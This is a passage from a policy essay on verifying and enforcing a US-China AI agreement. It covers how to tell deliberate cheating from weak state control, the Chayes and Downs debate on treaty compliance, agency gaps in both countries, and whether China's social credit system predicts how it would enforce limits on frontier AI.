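The ranking covers research on verification, which is much less risky than being inspected. Chinese and American engineers could design a power sensor together in Singapore without either country allowing it into a data centre. Joint research might still reduce one problem of perception, because a government is more likely to trust a device its own engineers helped to build.

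### When a breach looks like cheating

A government designs an agreement partly around what it thinks its rival can control. An American official who believes that Beijing scores every citizen and directs every company will see each breach as deliberate. He will also distrust a clean inspection, because a state with that much control could prepare the site and coach the staff. He will probably want surprise visits, automatic penalties and sensors that Chinese officials can't access, and he will see little point in helping Chinese regulators do their jobs.

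Research on fragmented governance suggests that Beijing might sign an agreement in good faith and then fail to make a company or a province comply. An automatic penalty would punish the central government for something it had tried to prevent, and could convince it that Washington never wanted the agreement to work. To reduce this risk, the agreement could include rules that name companies as well as governments, support for the agencies that enforce them, and time to correct a breach before any penalty.

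Scholars of international law have argued about a similar choice since the 1990s. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually try to keep their treaties. When states fail, it is often because of vague wording, a lack of capacity or the time it takes to change an economy. Punishment doesn't fix these problems, so the Chayeses recommended clearer rules, openness and technical help.

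George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states have complied well with treaties mainly because most treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. An agreement that requires a large change also gives states a strong incentive to cheat, so it needs penalties large enough to remove the gain from cheating.

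Both arguments apply to AI, but to different agreements. Neither government has obviously broken the Bletchley Declaration, but Downs and his colleagues would say that this proves nothing, because the declaration requires so little. A training limit would require much more, and a company that exceeded it could put itself and its country months ahead of competitors. Goodwill and technical help are unlikely to be enough for such a limit, but they could be enough for a duty to report incidents, where the main problem may be that nobody has decided which agency should make the report.

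Asia Society's 2026 study describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both capitals, where the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with power. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise but can't stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026, the White House forced out the center's new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

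In China, the Cyberspace Administration, several ministries, the security services and the army all have an interest in AI, but no agency has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Asia Society argues that divided agencies help explain why agreements between leaders can lead to so little, as happened after the 2024 Geneva talks, when the official dialogue did not continue under the next American president. It doesn't claim that bureaucracy matters more than mistrust.

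A Chinese official could likewise mistake an American company's secret training run for official policy if he thinks that American AI companies carry out a government strategy. The government might not have known about the run, or might have lacked the legal power to stop it.

A government can also use its own fragmentation as an excuse. If Washington accepted every claim that a rogue company was to blame for a violation, Beijing could cheat through companies. The Soviet Union did something similar when it hid weapons research in a supposedly civilian network.

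A government's response to a breach would help show whether it had cheated or had failed to control a company. A government that had lost control would presumably want to stop the training run, let inspectors see the site and punish those responsible. One that had ordered the run would have reasons to delay. An agreement could set a deadline for these steps, perhaps 30 days, and impose penalties only if the government missed it. A guilty government might still sacrifice a company to protect a larger project, and an innocent one might refuse to open a site that also did military work. But the method would work well enough under either view of China that Washington could sign without first determining which was correct.

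### How far social credit is a guide to frontier AI

No research appears to have tested whether the findings on social credit also hold for frontier AI in China. The two differ greatly. Social credit involves dozens of national institutions, hundreds of cities and millions of companies, and local officials have often had little reason to share their records. Only a few Chinese companies can train the most advanced models. These companies need huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide, and the country's top leaders follow their work.

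Beijing could therefore probably enforce a training limit much better than it has enforced common standards for blacklists. Even within the social credit system, cities stopped punishing people for low scores once the central government clearly told them to stop. An order to a few companies to keep training runs below a set number of operations would be at least as specific. If one of the leading companies openly broke it, Washington would have good reason to suspect that a senior official had approved it.

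China's social credit system is a better guide to the parts of an agreement that involve many people and places. A complete list of China's AI chips is one such part, because provinces, universities and smaller companies may hold chips that no central agency has counted. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and including them would make the list even longer. Local governments might also protect a company that brings them jobs and investment, as they often did with polluting factories.

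*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. But it also describes China's civil nuclear industry as a success by most accounts. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites there alongside two Chinese bodies, both within Party-led ministries. These bodies aren't independent, but they have enough technical skill and outside scrutiny for the system to work.

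Nuclear power, like frontier AI, has few sites, uses large equipment and gets close attention from national leaders. The resemblance ends when a company publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese developers do. Thousands of people can then modify the model on ordinary hardware, and neither Beijing nor Washington could promise to control what they do with it.
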